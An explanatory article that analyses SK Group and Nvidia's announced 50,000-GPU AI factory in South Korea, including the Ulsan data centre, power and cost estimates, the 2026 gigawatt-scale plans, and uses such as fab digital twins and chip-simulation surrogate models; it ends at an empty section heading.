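# SK Group's 50,000-GPU Nvidia AI factory in South Korea

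## What did SK Group and Nvidia announce in October 2025?

On 31 October 2025, the South Korean conglomerate SK Group and the American chip company Nvidia announced an "AI factory" in South Korea, a computing cluster with more than 50,000 of Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs). They made the announcement in Gyeongju, which was hosting the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit, and SK's chairman, Chey Tae-won, met Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, there the same day. In its press release, Nvidia (2025) said the target for finishing a first phase was late 2027, and that it expected the complete system to be one of the largest AI factories in the country.

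A GPU is a processor that does many calculations at once. People once used GPUs mainly for video-game graphics, but most large AI models now train and run on them. Nvidia held 92% of the market for data-centre GPUs, according to figures from the research firm IoT Analytics cited by Jo (2025) in *How 260,000 Nvidia chips could redefine Korea’s AI ambitions*. "AI factory" is Nvidia's name for a data centre built to train and run AI models. According to Cheon, in *Nvidia provides 260,000 GPUs to Korea*, the company uses the term to distinguish places that produce "intelligence" from ordinary data centres, and expects them to do for industry what electricity once did. An AI factory can occupy more than one building, as SK's does.

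SK Group, South Korea's second-largest conglomerate, is both a supplier to Nvidia and a customer. It has 198 companies in fields from semiconductors to energy. One of them, SK hynix, makes memory chips and is a main supplier of the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that sits beside Nvidia's GPUs and feeds them data. Another, SK Telecom, is a telecoms operator that also builds and runs the group's AI data centres and clouds.

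Jo put South Korea's total stock of AI GPUs at about 65,000, so SK alone was proposing to increase it by roughly three quarters with its 50,000. The AI factory would hold nearly fifty times as many GPUs as Haein, a cluster SK Telecom had opened in August 2025 with just over 1,000 of Nvidia's B200s. SK Telecom's *SKT, 최신 GPU 클러스터 ‘해인’ 가동 K-소버린 AI 인프라 구축에 앞장* (2025) describes Haein as the largest single cluster offered for rent in the country.

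### The two parts of the AI factory

SK Group (2025) named two projects as parts of the AI factory. One is the Manufacturing AI Cloud, with about 2,000 RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition GPUs. It is mainly for running digital twins, computer models of plants on which engineers can test changes before making them in the plant. SK hynix plans to use the cloud first at its Icheon campus and later at the Yongin chip cluster. SK also promised access to government agencies, public institutions and Korean startups. The other project is a data centre in the south-eastern city of Ulsan, which SK is building with Amazon Web Services. SK aims for it to reach 100 megawatts by 2027.

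The 2,000 GPUs are 4% of the 50,000 total. If the total covers only these two projects, the other 48,000 or so would have to be in Ulsan.

There may be other projects besides these two. In the Korean version of the release, SK Telecom's *SK, 엔비디아 기반 ‘제조 AI 클라우드’ 구축해 제조업 탈바꿈* (2025), the word *deung* follows the two projects. It usually means "and others", though Korean writers also use it just to close a list. The Korea Daily's *Nvidia bets big on Korea’s AI future with 260,000 Blackwell processors* reported that "some" of the remaining GPUs would go to Ulsan, so others may go to a third site. Nvidia called the 2,000 GPUs an "initial deployment", so the Manufacturing AI Cloud may grow, but even at five times its announced size it would account for only a fifth of the total.

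### The national supply of 260,000 GPUs

SK's AI factory was part of a larger package. On the same day, Nvidia (2025) announced more than 260,000 GPUs for the South Korean government and four companies. The table lists the number announced for each, with the chips and dates that Nvidia and the recipients gave. Blackwell is the generation of GPUs that Nvidia was selling at the time.

| Recipient | GPUs | Chips named | Dates given |
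|---|---|---|---|
| Government | about 50,000 | Blackwell "and other" GPUs for the first 13,000 | "over the next several years" |
| Samsung Electronics | more than 50,000 | none for the total | "over the next several years" |
| SK Group | more than 50,000 | RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell for about 2,000, none for the rest | first phase by late 2027 |
| Hyundai Motor Group | 50,000 | Blackwell | none |
| Naver Cloud | more than 60,000 | RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell and other Blackwell GPUs | none |

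The four shares of 50,000 GPUs and the one of 60,000 total 260,000. They also fit the science ministry's account in The Asia Business Daily's *Government Teams Up with Nvidia to Bring in 260,000 GPUs*, which lists about 50,000 GPUs for the public sector and more than 200,000 for companies. Naver Cloud, the cloud arm of the internet company Naver, hosts some of the government's GPUs in addition to its own 60,000.

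SK was the only recipient with a completion date, though it covers only a first phase of unstated size. Samsung (2025) gave a timeframe of the next several years. Hyundai Motor Group (2025) said it aimed to use 50,000 GPUs but gave no delivery date. Six days after the announcement, Naver Cloud's chief executive, Kim Yuwon, told reporters that the timetable for its GPUs was still undecided. In The Asia Business Daily's *Naver Cloud*, Kim added that even if all 60,000 arrived overnight, the company would still have to find data centres for them. Jo wrote, without citing a source for the dates, that the national rollout would run from 2026 to 2030, while The Korea Daily reported that the timeline was undisclosed.

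Nvidia named Blackwell only for Hyundai's and Naver's GPUs, part of the government's first batch and SK's 2,000, but much of the Korean press described all 260,000 GPUs as Blackwell chips. The difference matters for SK because its cluster, whose first phase ends in late 2027, could well use a later generation. SK Telecom and Nvidia chose Vera Rubin, Blackwell's successor, for a much bigger AI factory they announced in July 2026.

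The stated size of SK's factory varied between announcements. In its release on SK, Nvidia wrote that the group "is building" a factory with more than 50,000 GPUs. The body of the national release has SK "designing" one that "can host" that many, which is a weaker claim because a hall with room for 50,000 GPUs may hold far fewer. Martin's post on Nvidia's blog, *Korea Joins AI Industrial Revolution*, gives "up to 50,000" GPUs each for Samsung, SK and Hyundai, but a few lines later describes an SK factory able to hold up to 60,000. The government's share also varied within the national release, from "over 50,000" in the summary to "up to 50,000" in the text. Fifty thousand therefore looks like a round planning number rather than a count of chips on order.

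### Where the two companies' accounts differ

Nvidia announced the AI factory first and described the smaller industrial cloud further down, while SK Group led with the Manufacturing AI Cloud and mentioned the 50,000 GPUs late in its release, in a paragraph that opens with "Meanwhile".

The order seems to have misled at least one reporter. *Korea secures 260,000 Nvidia GPUs for AI push* (Jo, 2025) called the factory's 50,000 GPUs the backbone of a national "manufacturing AI cloud", which would make that cloud about 25 times larger than the one SK described.

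The first phase is probably the Ulsan data centre, though neither company said so in its announcement. Nvidia gave the late-2027 date in its release on SK but did not mention Ulsan. SK Group gave a target of 100 megawatts by 2027 for Ulsan but did not mention a first phase.

The SK Group and Nvidia announcements conflict, or nearly conflict, on which company would provide the 2,000 GPUs for the Manufacturing AI Cloud. SK Group wrote that SK hynix would deploy them and SK Telecom would operate them. The Korean text divides the work the same way, but its verb for SK hynix's part (*doip-hada*, to bring in or adopt) could mean a purchase or a lease. Nvidia attributed the cloud and its GPUs to SK Telecom. On 3 November, SK Telecom (2025) announced that it planned to acquire "more than 2,000" of these GPUs itself. Perhaps one company is paying and the other is placing the order. The sum is small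 relative to the whole project, but the cloud is the project's best-defined part, and the buyer is still unclear from public sources.

Neither company gave the model, price or owner of the remaining 48,000 GPUs, or a date by which all 50,000 would be running. Ownership is unclear in Ulsan because Amazon Web Services is a partner there, so the GPUs in the building could belong to an SK company, to Amazon or to a customer that rents the space. Nvidia wrote that the AI factory would serve SK's subsidiaries and outside organisations through "GPU-as-a-service", meaning that users rent computing time and the operator runs the hardware. That does not establish who will buy the GPUs.

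### Estimates of the cost, and the question of commitment

Korean journalists reported estimates of the price. Cheon cited an industry estimate of $30,000 to $40,000 for each GB200, the Blackwell product expected to make up most of the supply, and a total of 10 to 14 trillion won for all 260,000 GPUs. Jo put the whole deal at up to $10 billion, which is in the same range. Jo also gave a price of up to $70,000 for a single AI GPU, but that must be the top of the market, because all 260,000 GPUs would total about $18 billion at that price.

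SK's 50,000 GPUs would cost $1.5 billion to $2 billion at Cheon's unit prices and $3.5 billion at Jo's upper price. As a rough check, Hyundai's 50,000 GPUs would cost at most $60,000 each, because The Korea Daily reported that Hyundai and Nvidia's joint investment of $3 billion included their value. These figures are too uncertain to serve as a budget for SK, whose mix of chips is unknown.

It is harder to establish whether anyone was bound to deliver or to buy, though the press used strong words at the time. The Korea Daily wrote that the companies had "sealed landmark deals", and The Asia Business Daily reported in *Lee Meets with Jensen Huang, Creates Friendly Atmosphere with "Chimaek" Gathering Mention* that President Lee Jae-myung had "secured a promise" of supply from Huang. Cheon reported that Nvidia planned to give South Korean buyers priority.

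The documents signed that day were only memorandums of understanding, which are statements of shared intentions. Hyundai, Nvidia and the science ministry signed one that, according to the ministry, covered cooperation on GPU supply. Naver (2025) announced one with Nvidia on a software platform for industry, and SK Telecom signed one on research into AI in mobile networks. Neither SK Group nor Nvidia mentioned any signed document for the 50,000 GPUs.

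Nvidia also wrote at the end of its release that the statements in it were not a "commitment, promise, or legal obligation". This reads like standard legal small print, and it mostly concerns the features and timing of Nvidia's products. The missing contract is better evidence that the project was still only a plan.

On 2 November, days after the announcement, President Donald Trump told the American broadcaster CBS that no one outside the United States would have the most advanced chips. He was answering a question about China, but The Asia Business Daily's *Ha Jungwoo, Chief of AI Future Planning, appears on JTBC YouTube* (2025) noted the concern that the policy might extend to allies such as South Korea. The South Korean government had received its first GPUs by the start of December, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Initial Batch of Nvidia GPUs Arrives in Korea*. This is evidence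 that Nvidia could ship to the country, but those GPUs belonged to the government's share and don't show whether SK's order would be delivered.

In June 2026, Nvidia (2026) announced a gigawatt-scale cloud that SK Telecom would build, and in July Nvidia (2026) reported letters of intent with SK for up to 2 gigawatts. Neither release mentions the 50,000 GPUs announced in October 2025, either as a completed order or as the first part of the larger project. A purchase contract for them may still exist, either in private or in a company filing. Kan, Wang and Patel (2026), in *Korea’s Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment*, found that even the public announcement of the 2-gigawatt plan included no guaranteed volume of GPUs or preferential allocation.

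## Where will the GPUs stand, and when will they run?

Ulsan is the only large site that SK has named for its AI factory. In June 2025, four months before the Nvidia deal, SK announced a data centre there with Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing arm. SK expects to open it in late 2027. By a rough calculation, the first building will have enough power for 20,000 to 24,000 GPUs, and the site won't have enough for 50,000 until early 2029. SK announced much larger sites in 2026, but in November it was still negotiating with possible customers for them and did not expect to open any before the second half of 2029.

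### The Ulsan data centre

The data centre is in Ulsan's Mipo National Industrial Complex, on land that SK Telecom's subsidiary SK Broadband bought from another group company, SK Chemicals. Ryu Young-sang, then chief executive of SK Telecom, had wanted to build near Seoul, where most customers are. According to Asia Business Daily's *Ulsan, the 'Home of SK'...Laying the Groundwork for a Quantum Leap*, Chey Chang-won, who chairs the group's SUPEX Council, persuaded him to build in Ulsan. Power is harder to obtain near Seoul, and SK has its own supply in Ulsan.

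SK Multi Utility, a subsidiary of SK Chemicals, runs a 300 MW gas-fired power plant next to the site. The plant will supply the data centre directly, with the national utility KEPCO as backup. SK Gas plans to use the cold from its liquefied natural gas to help cool the servers.

SK and AWS broke ground for a data center in Ulsan on 29 August 2025. Under their 15-year partnership, SK builds and maintains the facility and its power and cooling, while AWS installs and runs the servers and finds the customers (The Korea Times, *SK, AWS break ground for AI data center in Ulsan*). Jie (2025), in *SK Group teams up with AWS*, put the investment at 7 trillion won ($5.1 billion), with $4 billion to come from AWS.

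The reported opening dates vary. KED Global's *SK, AWS to build South Korea’s largest, multibillion-dollar AI data center* cites people familiar with the project, who said SK would deliver 41 MW by November 2027 and 103 MW by February 2029. Reports from the groundbreaking gave nearly the same phases. But SK Group's target in October 2025 was 100 MW by 2027, and in April 2026 SK Telecom's *SK Group Establishes Foundation for AI Collaboration with Vietnam* still described the 100 MW centre as "targeted for completion in 2027".

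The phased dates are probably more reliable, because they are more specific and SK does not seem to have announced that it is speeding up the second phase. SK may have been using the first building's opening date for the whole site.

The site was still under construction when SK's chairman, Chey Tae-won, inspected it on 10 September 2026. Financial News' *SK Chairman Chey Tae-won Inspects Ulsan AI Data Center* (2026) reported a target of operation by the end of 2027. SK could meet that target by opening only the 41 MW building.

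### Amazon's 60,000 GPUs and SK's 50,000

Press reports in June 2025 said the Ulsan data centre would have 60,000 GPUs. In October SK Group counted the same data centre as part of its 50,000-GPU AI factory. None of the three companies appears to have said publicly whether the two figures include the same GPUs, or who will own them.

Both sets would be hard to fit into the site as planned. If the 48,000 or so GPUs outside the Manufacturing AI Cloud joined Amazon's 60,000 at Ulsan, 103 MW would provide less than 1 kilowatt (kW) for each. Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell GPU, can draw about 1 kW by itself, and the rest of the server and the cooling also need power. So either the two sets are largely the same machines, or most of SK's GPUs will go somewhere else or wait for a later expansion of Ulsan.

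Some evidence suggests that the AI factory and the Ulsan project are the same. Nvidia's blog post of October 2025 described an SK factory with room for up to 60,000 GPUs, which matches the figure for Ulsan. The Tribune, an Indian newspaper, also described the Manufacturing AI Cloud and the Ulsan project as together forming an Nvidia GPU cluster. But when SK Group (2025) announced the AWS deal, it promised only servers with "world-class semiconductors", without naming a chip maker. Amazon designs its own AI chips, so the supplier could have been a company other than Nvidia.

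If they are the same machines, Amazon probably owns them. AWS is responsible for the servers, and at the $30,000 to $40,000 per GPU reported in the Korean press, 60,000 GPUs would cost about $1.8 billion to $2.4 billion, well within its $4 billion. The remaining $1.1 billion of the budget would not cover even 50,000. Most of what SK and Nvidia presented as SK's AI factory would then be Amazon's servers in an SK building. That is hard to reconcile with the GPU rental service Nvidia described, unless SK's customers rented through AWS.

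### How many GPUs the power can feed

Ulsan's planned 103 MW works out to about 2.1 kW per GPU for 50,000 GPUs, or 1.7 kW for 60,000. The ratio is similar at Naver's planned AI factory in Sejong, which NVIDIA's *At AI Summit, South Korea Outlines Its AI Future* lists at 200 MW and roughly 100,000 GPUs, or about 2 kW each.

These figures include each GPU's share of the processors, memory and network equipment around it. They also include cooling if the megawatts are the site's total power, but SK has not said whether they are. If SK was counting only the computing equipment, the same 103 MW could power more GPUs. The number of GPUs also depends on the chip, since an RTX PRO 6000, for example, uses much less power than a B200.

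Ulsan's first 41 MW would power about 20,000 GPUs at 2 kW each, or about 24,000 at 1.7 kW, still less than half of the 50,000. Running all 50,000 on 41 MW would leave 0.8 kW for each, less than a B200 alone can draw. Ulsan would therefore reach 50,000 only with its second phase, reportedly due in February 2029.

This is consistent with Nvidia's late-2027 date, which was only for a first phase. But for all 50,000 GPUs to be running by then, more than half would have to be installed outside Ulsan.

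### The larger plans of 2026

In the summer of 2026, SK began announcing gigawatt-scale data centres. The table lists the plans in order, with the number of GPUs each could power at 2 kW per GPU. The plans overlap, so their totals can't be added.

| Date | Plan | Power | First opening announced | GPUs at 2 kW each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 June | AI cloud on Nvidia's platform | "gigawatt-scale" | 2027 | about 500,000 per GW |
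| 5 July | data centres across South Korea | 15 GW | 2029 | about 7.5 million |
| 24 July | AI factory with Vera Rubin chips | up to 2 GW | 2027 | about 1 million |
| 11 September | expansion of Ulsan | 900 MW | none | about 450,000 |

Nvidia said that under the June plan, SK Telecom would use DSX, Nvidia's standard design for AI factories. Nvidia said the first factory would come online in 2027 but did not give its site or size. Digital Today reported that SK Telecom would start with Blackwell GPUs and add Vera Rubin GPUs later.

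On 29 June Chey put the cost of 15 GW of data centres at about 1,000 trillion won, according to 고 (2026), in *SK, '2100조 투자' 승부수···메모리 벨트에 데이터센터 조성(종합)*. A week later SK Telecom (2026) gave a cost of about 70 trillion won per gigawatt, or about 1,050 trillion won for 15 GW. The Ulsan data centre works out at almost the same rate, 68 trillion won per gigawatt. This suggests that both figures include the servers as well as the buildings.

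SK Telecom said it would open the first 5 GW in stages from 2029. It listed more than 2 GW in the south-east, starting with Ulsan, and 1 GW in the south-west, which left up to 2 GW without a stated location. Later that month, when it founded a subsidiary to develop the sites, SK Telecom also mentioned the central Chungcheong region and gave 2035 as the date for the full 15 GW.

The letters of intent that SK and Nvidia signed on 24 July covered memory chips and AI factories worth more than $500 billion in total. Nvidia (2026) described the AI factory as the cloud announced in June, now up to 2 GW in size. At 2 kW per GPU, that is about a million GPUs, or twenty times the number announced in October 2025. At SK Telecom's cost per gigawatt, 2 GW would cost 140 trillion won, or roughly $100 billion, so most of the $500 billion would have to be for memory.

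SK also put the cost of its 2 GW or more in the south-east at about 140 trillion won, including foreign investment, according to *최태원 "울산 AI데이터센터 900MW 확대 상당히 진척…곧 발표 가능"* (김, 2026). The Nvidia factory and the south-eastern cluster may be the same project. The matching cost is weak evidence for this, though, since any 2 GW project would cost 140 trillion won at SK Telecom's rate.

In September, talks on expanding the Ulsan AI data center had reached 900 MW, 전 (2026) reported in *최태원 SK 회장, “울산 AI 데이터센터 협의, 900㎿까지 진척”*. Chey was describing those talks, rather than construction, when he told reporters that "Ulsan has almost come all the way to 900 megawatts", as Lee (2026) translated it in *SK chairman says Ulsan AI data center expansion nearing 900 megawatts*. 김 explained that the 900 MW would be added to the 100 MW under construction. Chey thought SK might be able to announce the expansion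 soon.

### SK Horizon and SK Hyper

SK Telecom gave investors a more cautious account on its 4 November 2026 earnings call. It has divided its data centres between two companies, and only one of those companies has a site under construction.

SK Horizon, which SK Telecom is splitting off from SK Broadband, will take over the 100 MW project in Ulsan. SK Telecom expects to complete the split in the first quarter of 2027. The American investment firm KKR and a consortium of two Korean firms, IMM Investment and Stonebridge Capital, have agreed to invest 3.08 trillion won for 49% of SK Horizon. According to SK Telecom, SK Horizon will have 318 MW in total across eight operating data centres and new ones, including those in Ulsan and Guro, a district of Seoul. Not all of this money will pay for construction. Financial News' *Inside the 3 Trillion Won KKR and IMM Investment in "SK Horizon"* (2026)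 described a two-step deal in which SK Telecom first sells existing shares and receives the cash itself, and SK Horizon then issues new shares.

SK Hyper, which SK Telecom founded in July and wholly owns, is to develop the gigawatt sites. SK Telecom has approved up to 750 billion won for it by 2030, mainly for land and substations. That is about 1% of the cost of a one-gigawatt site.

On the call, SK Telecom's chief financial officer, Park Jong-seok, said SK Hyper had building permits for part of its planned capacity in Ulsan and was discussing specific terms with three or four global companies. Park aimed to secure the first customers by the first half of 2027 at the latest and to open data centres in stages from the second half of 2029. *SKT "AIDC 2029년 가동 목표⋯5G SA는 12월 상용화"* (안, 2026) reports these details. Park also said that SK Horizon had most of its contracts and financing in place,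 while SK Hyper still had to sign customers and raise money.

By "almost" in September, Chey therefore seems to have meant that negotiations were going well. SK does not appear to have announced a signed customer for the 900 MW by early December.

### Which site is the "first AI factory"?

If SK Hyper's sites start to open in late 2029, the AI factory that SK Telecom and Nvidia promised for 2027 must be somewhere else. They have not publicly named its site.

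The Ulsan data centre may not be the site of the AI Factory, although its first building is due at the right time. SK Telecom mentioned the two separately in its July 2026 release on the 15 GW plan, and Digital Today treated the AWS project in Ulsan as adding to SK's capacity alongside the Nvidia factory. SK Telecom also wants to run its own cloud on Nvidia's GPUs, whereas in Ulsan AWS runs the servers and deals with the customers.

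Seoul is another possibility. *SKT 3Q 영업익 5523억·1040% ↑⋯"통신·AI 두 축으로 회복과 성장"* (안, 2026) reports that SK Horizon's projects in Ulsan and Seoul total about 180 MW. That leaves about 80 MW for Seoul, which would be enough for some 40,000 GPUs at 2 kW each. SK Telecom already runs its Haein cluster at a data centre in the city's Gasan area. None of this shows that the AI factory will be in Seoul, and a small first installation could go into almost any of SK's existing buildings. Even if Ulsan is the first phase announced in October 2025, the "first AI factory" of the June 2026 plan may be a different project.

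### Power, money and customers

The gas plant beside the Ulsan data centre can produce three times the power needed for the first 100 MW, but a 1 GW site would need more than three such plants. Fierce Network's *SK Telecom spins up SK Hyper for 15GW AI data center buildout* cites analysts who warn that power is a major constraint on data centres across the region. An industry official told Digital Today that securing power and customers mattered more than putting up the buildings.

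SK Telecom says South Korea has a stable supply of electricity from nuclear power and natural gas. When SK broke ground in 2025, it was also pursuing a 6 GW floating wind project off Ulsan. Asked about the data centres in September 2026, Chey pointed to SK Innovation, the group's energy company, which is developing electrical systems for them and has partners and investment plans to do more. In November SK Telecom signed an agreement with Hyosung Heavy Industries, a power equipment maker, that includes a stable supply of equipment for 345-kilovolt substations. Telecompaper's *SK Telecom and Hyosung Heavy Industries partner on GW-scale AI data centres* reported the deal, which seems to be the latest concrete step on the gigawatt sites. Substations would help bring electricity to a site, but SK would still need someone to generate it.

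SK Telecom could not pay this cost alone. In the third quarter of 2026, its revenue was about 4.5 trillion won and its operating profit 552 billion won. At that rate, one gigawatt would cost nearly four years of revenue, or more than thirty years of operating profit. SK Telecom plans to share the cost with partners and lenders, and Park said on the November call that long-term customer contracts were an important basis for raising outside money. The company would still have to pay part of the cost itself, and Park said it might sell its stake in the American AI company Anthropic, depending on market conditions and how much money it needs for investments such as data centres.

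SK Hyper will therefore struggle to borrow until some of the three or four negotiations end in contracts. Digital Today also raised depreciation as a problem, because Nvidia releases new GPUs so quickly that an operator may have to replace expensive equipment early. Until then, the operator needs to keep the equipment busy to earn back its cost.

Chairman Chey voiced a similar concern at the Ulsan forum in September, when he said he worried about spending huge sums and earning little back. He added that AI businesses must eventually earn their own revenue and reinvest it. SK Telecom bases its case for demand partly on a forecast by the consulting firm McKinsey that the United States alone will be about 15 GW short of data-centre capacity by 2030. But an American shortage will help SK only if American companies are willing to run their work in South Korea. SK Broadband's Jo Jungmin had expected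 to offer the first 100 MW in Ulsan to Korean manufacturers, shipbuilders and petrochemical companies, and to look abroad only if they didn't need all of it.

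## What will SK hynix and SK Telecom use the GPUs for?

SK hynix, SK's memory-chip maker, will be the first customer. In October 2025, SK and Nvidia described four uses for the GPUs: digital twins of chip plants, faster simulation for chip design, AI agents for SK hynix's staff, and rental to outside organisations. SK Telecom has since finished a trial of the digital twins, and SK hynix is using AI in its chip simulations. The only public figure for how much any of this has helped SK hynix seems to come from an Nvidia talk. The Manufacturing AI Cloud would run much of this work, but SK does not appear to have announced that it is operating.

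### Digital twins of chip plants

In a chip plant, or fab, silicon wafers pass back and forth between machines for weeks. Testing a new layout on a digital twin avoids stopping the line, which would reduce output.

SK Telecom builds its models with Omniverse, Nvidia's software libraries for 3D simulation. Engineers convert drawings of the building and its machines into OpenUSD, a common format for 3D scenes, and combine them into one model. Because the model of a whole fab is a very large file, SK Telecom is working to make it load faster and use less memory, and has developed AI agents that automate part of the conversion. The digital twin also needs current data from the machines to track the real plant.

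Suppose SK hynix wanted to add an etching machine to a busy part of a fab. Engineers would place it in the twin and check that it fits and that technicians can reach it for maintenance. They would then test its effect on wafer transport. Wafers in a modern fab mostly travel in sealed boxes, on carriers that hang from ceiling rails. The engineers could load a normal day's deliveries into the twin and have an optimiser search for the routes with the least delay. If carriers queued at a junction, they could move the machine or change the routes, then run the day again. They would alter the real line only once the plan worked in the model. The plan could still fail in the fab if the model had the wrong processing times or left out breakdowns.

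SK hynix (2026) named cuOpt, Nvidia's open-source optimiser, as a tool for planning the movement of "autonomous mobile robots and other fab assets". It did not say whether those assets include the ceiling carriers.

SK Telecom completed a proof of concept for a digital twin at an SK hynix fab in 2025. Nvidia presented the work in its keynote at the GTC Taipei conference on 1 June 2026, according to *SKT, 엔비디아와 AI 팩토리 GW급 확장…'풀스택 AI 인프라' 구축 (종합)* (서, 2026). SK Telecom said it had applied digital twins to SK hynix's fabs and would commercialise them in phases, in line with SK hynix's plan for an "Autonomous Fab" by 2030. It gave no figures for output, downtime or cost, and did not say how much of a fab the twin covers. The trial is good evidence that SK Telecom can build such a twin, but not that the twin makes a fab run better.

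It makes sense for SK to start at Icheon and move to Yongin later, because engineers at Icheon can check the digital twin against a working plant. Yongin may benefit more, because SK hynix is still building there and can change a layout before the machines arrive. Buntz (2026) pointed out in *SK Telecom puts SK hynix fabs into an NVIDIA Omniverse twin* that memory makers are adding capacity so quickly that layout errors have become expensive.

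Samsung, a competitor of SK hynix, also announced Omniverse digital twins of its own fabs in October 2025. Nvidia says TSMC, the Taiwanese contract chipmaker and an SK hynix partner, is exploring a virtual fab to compare machine layouts before spending money on them.

### Simulating chips and how to make them

Chip engineers use technology computer-aided design (TCAD) to simulate a chip's manufacture and electrical behaviour. NVIDIA's *Using AI Physics for Technology Computer-Aided Design Simulations* describes two stages. Process simulation models manufacturing steps such as etching, which removes material from the wafer. Device simulation then calculates how the resulting 3D structure will behave electrically.

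The calculations are slow. A device solver divides a transistor into a mesh of thousands of points and works out the voltage and the state of the charges at each one. Because the charges alter the electric field, which in turn moves the charges, the solver has to repeat its calculation until the two agree, then do the same for the next applied voltage. In *Mesh-Native Physics-Informed Graph Surrogates for TCAD-in-the-Loop Design Space Exploration*, Popryho, Sadeghi and Partin-Vaisband (2026) timed a commercial solver on power transistors with different numbers of fins, the thin ridges that carry the current. The solver took about 19 minutes for 2 fins and more than 7.5 hours for 38.

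A neural network can learn to approximate the solver. Engineers run the solver on a sample of designs, train the network to predict the results, and use the network on new designs. One pass through the network then replaces all the repeated solving. Such a network is called a surrogate model, and PhysicsNeMo is Nvidia's toolkit for building one. Engineers can also add known physics to the training, so that the network minimises

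total error = data error + λ × physics error

The data error measures how far the network's predictions are from the solver's results. The physics error measures how badly those predictions violate an equation that the real device must obey, and λ sets the weight given to the physics error.

SK hynix has used PhysicsNeMo to model etching. Its network treats the structure as a graph of connected points and predicts how the shape changes over small time steps. The team chose this design partly because it can learn from fewer simulations than some alternatives. Rebuilding the mesh at each step made the predictions more accurate, though Nvidia did not report by how much. The team hopes to evaluate tens of thousands of process cases this way.

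Tim Costa, Nvidia's head of semiconductor engineering, said in Seoul on 3 November 2025 that Nvidia and SK hynix had seen "up to a 360-fold improvement in performance" in process simulation, according to Asia Business Daily's *Nvidia* (2025). The article does not identify the simulation, the hardware or the error. Its headline misleadingly applies the number to "chip process efficiency", although only the simulation got faster and SK hynix still takes as long as before to etch a wafer.

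### Tests of speed and accuracy

Researchers outside SK hynix have published much larger speed-ups, along with the details of their tests. In *Physics-informed AI Accelerated Retention Analysis of Ferroelectric Vertical NAND*, Jeong, Cho and colleagues (2026) from Georgia Tech, Samsung and Nvidia used PhysicsNeMo to predict how well an experimental type of memory cell keeps its data. They trained a neural network on 120 simulations, covering five layer thicknesses, four temperatures and six storage times. This cut the time for a full set of simulations from 60 hours on a 52-core processor to about 10 seconds on one GPU. Adding physics to the training reduced the error by more than 40%.

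At 30 minutes per simulation, 60 hours is the time needed to run 120 simulations, the same number as in the training set. The researchers had to run these simulations before they had a network, so they would save time only on further conditions. They also measured the network's very close match to the solver (an R² of 0.998 for the cell's switching voltage) on the same 120 cases. For 350 kelvin, a temperature outside the training set, they showed that the predictions fell plausibly between the solver's results at 300 and 400 kelvin, which is a weaker check than running the solver at 350.

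In a harder test, Popryho and colleagues trained their network on 200 transistor designs with one to five fins, then tested it on 39 other designs with up to eight fins. The table gives the median error in the predicted maximum current, with and without physics in the training.

| Designs tested | Error with physics | Error without physics |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 fins, as in training | 14% | 7% |
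| 6 fins | 38% | 53% |
| 8 fins (one design) | 4% | about 300% |

The physics made this prediction worse on familiar designs but kept it from going badly wrong on the largest one. Even so, a 38% error just one fin beyond the training range is a problem for anyone designing something new. The 4% comes from a single transistor and may be luck.

The network was roughly 16,000 to 41,000 times faster than the solver, excluding the time to build the mesh. Building the mesh for a new design takes about 30 seconds, while a typical solve takes 20 to 60 minutes. By a rough calculation, the network is therefore about 40 to 120 times faster in practice on a new design. Costa's figure of 360 may include steps like meshing, or it may come from a different kind of test.

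An error of 14% would be too large for a final design, but engineers can still use the network to choose which designs to simulate properly. It ranked unseen designs by current in almost the same order as the solver did, even after training on only about 25 designs. Popryho and colleagues also trained five copies of the network and looked for designs where the copies' predictions differed. They ran the solver on the most informative candidates and added the results to the training set.

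GPUs can also run the original equations faster, without a surrogate's risk of error on unfamiliar designs. Nvidia reported that Applied Materials, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment, cut one materials simulation from five days on 64 processor cores to about two hours on a B200. In October 2025, SK hynix was testing whether Blackwell GPUs could speed up the TCAD software it buys from Synopsys. By June 2026 it was also using Nvidia's GPU libraries on its own simulation programs, but published no timings.

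None of the published surrogate tests needed a large cluster. Popryho and colleagues used a workstation with two RTX 4090 gaming cards, and Jeong and colleagues timed their network on a single older GPU. SK hynix's models are probably larger, and many engineers will want to use them at once. Even so, TCAD surrogates seem unlikely to fill more than a small part of a 50,000-GPU factory.

### AI agents for SK hynix's staff

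An AI agent is a language model that can carry out steps such as searching documents, querying a database or running a program. If an etching machine started to drift, for example, an engineer might ask an agent to find earlier cases in the maintenance records, compare the sensor readings and suggest what to inspect. The engineer would need to check the answer, because acting on a wrong one could spoil wafers.

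SK hynix's agents are to run on A.X, SK Telecom's language model. The company is building them with Nvidia's NIM, which packages AI models so that other software can call them. Nvidia said the agents would help more than 40,000 employees, from production staff to office workers, solve problems faster. It also listed them among the planned uses for the first 2,000 or so GPUs.

SK hynix wants to reach 40,000 people with the agents. In its October 2025 summary, Nvidia wrote that SK hynix "is deploying" agents, but later in the summary it described their benefits as yet to come and A.X as still in development. Since then, neither company seems to have published how many employees use the agents or how much time they save. In June 2026, SK hynix and Nvidia were exploring ways to connect agents to the digital twins so that an agent could use fab data and automate some tasks.

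### Why the Manufacturing AI Cloud uses RTX PRO 6000 cards

A digital twin of a fab requires both graphics and simulation, and the RTX PRO 6000 can handle both. Its dedicated ray-tracing hardware calculates how light would travel through a scene, which helps produce realistic images for engineers and simulated camera views for training robots. SK Telecom is also developing a platform for simulating and training robots with Nvidia's software, as 서 reported.

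The B200, which SK Telecom uses in its Haein cluster, is better than the RTX PRO 6000 for training large language models. It has about 180 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, while the RTX PRO 6000 has 96 gigabytes of GDDR7, a cheaper graphics memory with about a fifth of the bandwidth. B200s can also exchange data over NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between GPUs. The RTX cards use the slower PCIe connection found in ordinary computers. Connection speed matters in training because a large model is spread over many GPUs that constantly exchange results. The RTX cards can still run a finished model or train a small one, so SK hynix's agents and surrogates could share the cloud with its digital twins.

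It is unclear whether the Manufacturing AI Cloud is running. In November 2025, SK Telecom was still planning to acquire the GPUs. When it presented its digital twins in June 2026, it mentioned neither the cloud nor the RTX PRO 6000. The twins don't show that the cloud is running, because SK Telecom finished its trial in 2025 and could have used other machines. Nvidia wrote in October 2025 that SK hynix "is using" SK Telecom's cloud infrastructure, but in the same release it said that SK Telecom "plans to build" the industrial cloud. SK may have started the service without announcing it, or the service may be late.

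### Renting GPUs to other organisations

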